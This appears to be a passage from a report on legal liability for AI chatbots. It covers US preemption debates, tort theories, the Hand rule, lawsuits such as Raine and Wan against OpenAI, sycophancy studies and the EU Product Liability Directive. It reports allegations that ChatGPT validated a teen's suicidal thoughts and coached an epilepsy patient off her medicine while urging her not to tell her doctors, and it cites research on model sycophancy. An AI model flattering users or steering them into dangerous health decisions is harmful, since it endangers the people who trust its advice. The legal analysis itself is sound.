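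Congress could create a single rule by pre-empting state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that this would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which assumes that companies would adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them can have concerned the catastrophic risks of leading models, so the count is weak evidence of the burden on those models' developers. California's and New York's laws on those risks are so similar that a company could write one framework for both.

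Opponents fear that a federal rule would replace state laws with something weaker, or with nothing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said in the same debate that a proposed three-year block on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

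Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have so far failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, objects that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws.

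The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed replacing this bar with a federal minimum, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

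A federal floor that states can exceed is the better choice while nobody knows which rules work best. Illinois can test whether audits catch problems, and Congress can adopt them if they do. A floor would not give the industry the uniform rules it wants, and courts would have to decide which of two different laws is stricter. For instance, if a state required a brief report within 72 hours and federal law required a thorough one within 15 days, either law could be considered stricter. Congress could avoid many such disputes by letting developers file one report that satisfies both laws.

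Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so the broad ban on state laws that the White House wanted is unlikely to pass. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Developers should therefore plan to comply with the state laws, including New York's, which applies from 1 January.

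## When must a developer pay for harm its system caused?

Fines under the AI Act or California's SB 53 go to public authorities, not to the people harmed. If the father bleeds after taking ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice, he has to sue for compensation. In the United States he would rely mostly on state tort law, the largely court-made rules about when one party must pay for injuring another. These rules are much older than AI, and courts have only begun to apply them to chatbots.

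### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | What the father might point to |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed him reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused his injury | Testers had reported the fault with blood thinners, and the developer released the model anyway |
| Defective design | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused his injury | The developer could have made the model send such questions to a pharmacist |
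| Failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of a danger that users wouldn't recognise, and an adequate warning would have prevented the injury | His daughter would have phoned the pharmacy if her screen had told her that the model often missed drug interactions |

A careful company can still lose a design claim, because such a claim concerns the product, whereas negligence concerns the company's conduct. California's courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in Raine v. OpenAI make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other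 states instead expect the injured person to show that a safer design was feasible.

Failure-to-warn claims can also concern warnings to people other than the user. Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, reported that parents in North Carolina had sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter's conversations about suicide with its AI on a school laptop. They allege that Google gave parents and school administrators no fair warning of the danger. A notice on the girl's screen might not have helped her much, but a warning to the school could have led it to switch the function off.

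Some families also argue that breaking a safety law is negligence in itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits that cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. With this argument, the families would not have to debate what counts as reasonable care. But they would probably need evidence of what the company's staff knew and intended, because a model's words alone can hardly show that the company acted deliberately.

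### The Hand rule

The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board. Under his formula, a company must take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously injures five of them a year, and that each injury costs $10 million. A safeguard that reduced the injuries to three a year would save $20 million a year, or 20 cents per user. A developer that leaves out the safeguard is negligent if it costs $8 million a year, but not if it costs $30 million.

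The burden of a safeguard includes what users lose. If the safeguard also blocks 50 million useful answers, each worth 30 cents to the person who asked, the total burden rises from $8 million to $23 million, and the developer is no longer obliged to adopt it. A developer will be tempted to overvalue those answers, so a court should ask for evidence supporting the 30-cent figure.

The probability of injury is even harder to establish. If the safeguard had no effect and injuries continued to average five a year, about one year in four would still have three or fewer by chance. One good year is poor evidence that a safeguard works, so the developer needs to test for dangerous answers as well as count injuries.

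### The main cases

| Case | Filed | Court | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Federal court, Florida | Settled after a 2025 ruling let the main claims proceed |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | State court, San Francisco | Pending, coordinated with similar suits |
| Florida v. OpenAI | 1 June 2026 | State court, Florida | Pending |
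| Habib v. OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | State court, San Francisco | Pending, coordinated with similar suits |
| Wan v. OpenAI | 27 October 2026 | State court, San Francisco | Pending, with no ruling on the allegations |

Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot role-play service, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot had contributed to his death. In May 2025 the judge allowed her design and warning claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and was deciding only whether the case could continue. The ruling therefore partly supports both National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), which says the judge found the chatbot to be a product, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos.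 Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which says the question remained open.

The companies then settled on undisclosed terms without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. The ruling may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them, and no jury weighed the evidence.

In Raine, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts before his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help over 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The case was among 12 that a court coordinated in early 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 such suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman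 by 1 December. Coordination lets lawyers resolve disputes over shared documents once for all the suits, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

Charbel Habib's suit concerns his son Mathias, who was 15 and lived in Lebanon. Habib alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and, when Mathias spoke of suicide, neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is correct, some other explanations for his death are less likely, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

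One conversation can also lead to claims by different victims. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg sue OpenAI separately from the estate of his mother, whom he killed before killing himself. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

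Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is and of harming children. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, this was the first suit by a state against the company, and Uthmeier wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. A state can usually win penalties for misleading consumers without proving that the claim caused a particular death, so these cases avoid the hardest part of the families' suits, but the penalties don't compensate the families.

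The states also want to restrict OpenAI's future models. In September, Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the court had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The eight states want to bar self-improving models that OpenAI can't show to be aligned with human values. Whether or not such orders have merit, a judge in one liability case is badly placed to supervise the development of a technology and would need outside experts to do it.

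### Testing the Wan complaint

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. She worried that her medicine was affecting her speech in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. The parents claim negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence.

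To prove negligence, the plaintiffs must first show that OpenAI owed a duty of care. This should be the easiest element, because California law requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others, and OpenAI decided how its model would respond to questions about medicines.

Next, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Their lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made prescription guidance off-limits in the same way, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

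The comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to set firm limits, but a complete ban on prescription guidance is a poor alternative because it could keep a chatbot from telling someone not to stop an epilepsy drug suddenly. A narrower rule would make a stronger case. It would bar the model from planning a withdrawal that no doctor has approved and require it to urge immediate care when a user describes possible seizures. The New York Times found that Wan had expressed concern at least 158 times about reducing the drug, so the system had many chances to apply such a rule.

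OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court when these reports appeared. Publicly, it called her death heartbreaking and said that she had used an older model that was no longer available, and that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died, but that doesn't show whether its design was reasonable in January. By then OpenAI already offered newer models alongside it. If experts put her questions to those models and got safer answers, her parents would have good evidence that a better design was available.

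Causation will be harder to prove. A test after her death found the drug in her blood at about one-fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level, which fits the parents' account. But this kind of death also occurs in people who take their medicine as prescribed, so medical experts will have to say whether the reduction probably caused hers. The parents must also show that she wouldn't have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. The detailed schedule and the advice about her doctors support their case, but her own wish to reduce the drug supports OpenAI's.

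OpenAI could repeat its defence in Raine, where it attributed Adam's death to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things. Misuse is arguable when someone deliberately evades safeguards, but much less convincing when someone asks a health question in a product that OpenAI says more than 300 million people use for health and wellness questions every week. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, but a general disclaimer is weak protection if the model told her to keep the plan from the people treating her.

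A jury might still find that Wan was partly at fault for not consulting her neurologist. In California that would reduce the award rather than defeat the claim. If the jury set damages at $10 million and her share of the fault at 30%, OpenAI would owe her parents $7 million.

On the allegations alone, the arguments for duty and foreseeability look strong, the argument for a safer design looks promising, and causation is uncertain. The complaint presents excerpts that one side chose from a long chat history, so the full record could change any of these judgements.

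### What research on sycophancy can prove

Plaintiffs in several cases blame a design that made ChatGPT too eager to agree. The March 2026 study in *Science* gives them some support. It found that models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did. In a part of the study with 2,405 participants, sycophantic answers could leave people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a disagreement, according to Business Standard. A study in *Nature* the following month found that five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and other tasks, and endorsed false beliefs more often.

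These findings help show that sycophancy is a general tendency of the models, that it can affect what people believe, and that developers should know about it. They don't show that it caused a particular death, and becoming surer of one's side in a quarrel is very different from giving up an epilepsy drug.

The 49% figure can't fill that gap. If people endorsed 100 statements, the models would endorse 149, so only about a third of the models' endorsements would be extra. Someone who knew only that a model had agreed with a user would have to conclude that a person would probably have agreed too. A family needs more specific evidence, and chat logs often provide it. No ordinary neurologist would have endorsed the schedule that Wan's parents describe, and her own neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

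### A product, a publication or speech?

The families' design claims may fail before trial if ChatGPT isn't legally a product, because strict product liability doesn't apply to services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases, and it made a similar argument in October about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company had asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information.

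A 1991 federal appeals court decision helps OpenAI. The court rejected a suit by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. It held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot that explains Stoic philosophy resembles the book, while one that uses a patient's dose to write her a daily schedule looks more like the chart. Courts could reasonably treat the two uses differently, and families could still claim negligence if they failed to show that the chatbot was a product.

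Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects internet companies from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts dangerous medical advice on a social network, the network can usually rely on this law. The law fits a chatbot poorly because the developer's own model writes the answer. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a developer can't easily attribute an answer to the people whose texts the model learned from if the answer doesn't reproduce any of those texts. The developer would have a stronger defence if the chatbot only quoted a web page.

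Developers are therefore more likely to rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In Garcia, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge let the company raise its users' rights but wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. Opponents of protection argue that a model only predicts words and doesn't mean to express anything. Supporters reply that readers use its text as they use a person's, and that a government able to punish chatbots for dangerous ideas could control much of what people learn. The supporters' argument deserves weight even if a model intends nothing, because readers have rights too.

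### The social-media verdict

In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health when she was a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically, rather than particular posts. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content, and concluded that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred liability.

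The verdict shows that a jury can hold a technology company liable for psychological harm from a product's design. But it decides only one plaintiff's case, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Meta has said it expects to win on appeal. Other judges may also reject such claims. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because state law requires a physical injury for product liability.

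Chatbot cases also raise a speech problem that the social-media case largely avoided. Unlike endless scrolling, sycophancy is hard for a court to describe without looking at what the chatbot wrote. Developers will argue that an attack on such a design is an attack on speech. The families' best reply is to point to choices OpenAI made before any conversation began, such as rewarding answers that users liked, and to safeguards that would work whatever opinion the user held.

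### Europe's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may soon make it easier to sue over harm caused by an AI system. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which would greatly weaken the argument that ChatGPT is only a service. Claimants wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless, and bystanders could also claim. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not a loss of privacy by itself.

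The father must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

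A developer may answer that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was injured, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The father can reply that a newspaper only prints advice that someone else wrote, whereas the developer's software generated the advice about ibuprofen. His argument seems better, but the court has not decided the question for chatbots.

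The directive is also clearer than American law about tampering. Courts must consider a product's cybersecurity when they judge whether it is defective, and the company can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming an attacker who exploited the flaw. If someone poisoned the training data and the chatbot then gave the father dangerous advice, the developer would therefore need another defence. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it would struggle to do so if it had skipped the available tests. Member states may also remove this defence in some circumstances.

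Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product can still be liable for it, so a pharmacy that chose a free model might be unable to share the cost of compensation with the model's developer.

EU governments must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, but EU governments often miss such deadlines. If Ireland were late, the father couldn't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Irish courts would have to interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as possible, and he might have a claim against the state for the delay. A model that went on sale before the deadline, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, remains under the old rules, probably until its developer modifies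 it substantially.

The EU has no law on negligence by AI companies. The Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so the rules for claims based on fault will continue to vary from country to country.

### Strict liability, insurance and safe harbours

Strict liability would change who pays for the harm that remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. In the Hand rule example, three people a year are still seriously injured with the $8 million safeguard in place. Under negligence law, the developer has met its duty of care, so the three bear the $30 million in losses themselves. Strict liability would make the developer pay the $30 million, or 30 cents per user. The developer would still install the safeguard, because spending $8 million would save it $20 million in claims.

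Supporters of strict liability argue that charging every user 30 cents is fairer than letting three of them be ruined. Injured people also wouldn't have to reconstruct a developer's decisions from documents the developer controls. A developer that has to pay for every injury has a reason to look for new safeguards, whereas under negligence law it has less reason to do more than a court would consider reasonable.

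Critics reply that a developer would pay for every injury but earn little or nothing from the injuries it prevented. If a free chatbot persuades 50 people to go to hospital in time and harms three others, the developer pays for the three and earns nothing for the 50. The developer might then stop the chatbot from answering any medical questions, which would hurt people who can't easily see a doctor. The Wan family would also still have to argue about causation under strict liability.

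A sensible compromise would hold the developer strictly liable for physical injuries from ordinary uses it invites, such as answering health questions, but liable only for negligence when users commit crimes with the system. The developer can predict the first kind of harm and account for it in its prices much better than the second. Bystanders like the father, who gained nothing from the product, have the strongest claim to strict liability.

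A right to compensation is worth little if the developer can't pay. A start-up with $2 million can't cover a $10 million injury, so a legislature might require developers of risky systems to carry insurance. Insurers could then charge less to companies that test well, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and one faulty model can injure people in many places at once. If a model harmed one customer at each of 1,000 pharmacies, and each injury cost $500,000, insurers would owe $500 million in a single year. Some insurers are already wary, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

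Developers would prefer a safe harbour, meaning protection from some lawsuits for companies that follow set rules. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI to serve clients, provided that the developers publish certain information about their models. In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of other senators instead pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

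A safe harbour for developers that pass required tests gives them certainty, and it could reduce the fear of lawsuits that now discourages them from disclosing faults. But a developer may learn of a new danger a week after passing the tests. Courts should therefore treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut, rather than as immunity. If a developer met every published standard but ignored 40 complaints about its system's answers on blood thinners, someone harmed by those answers should still be able to recover damages.
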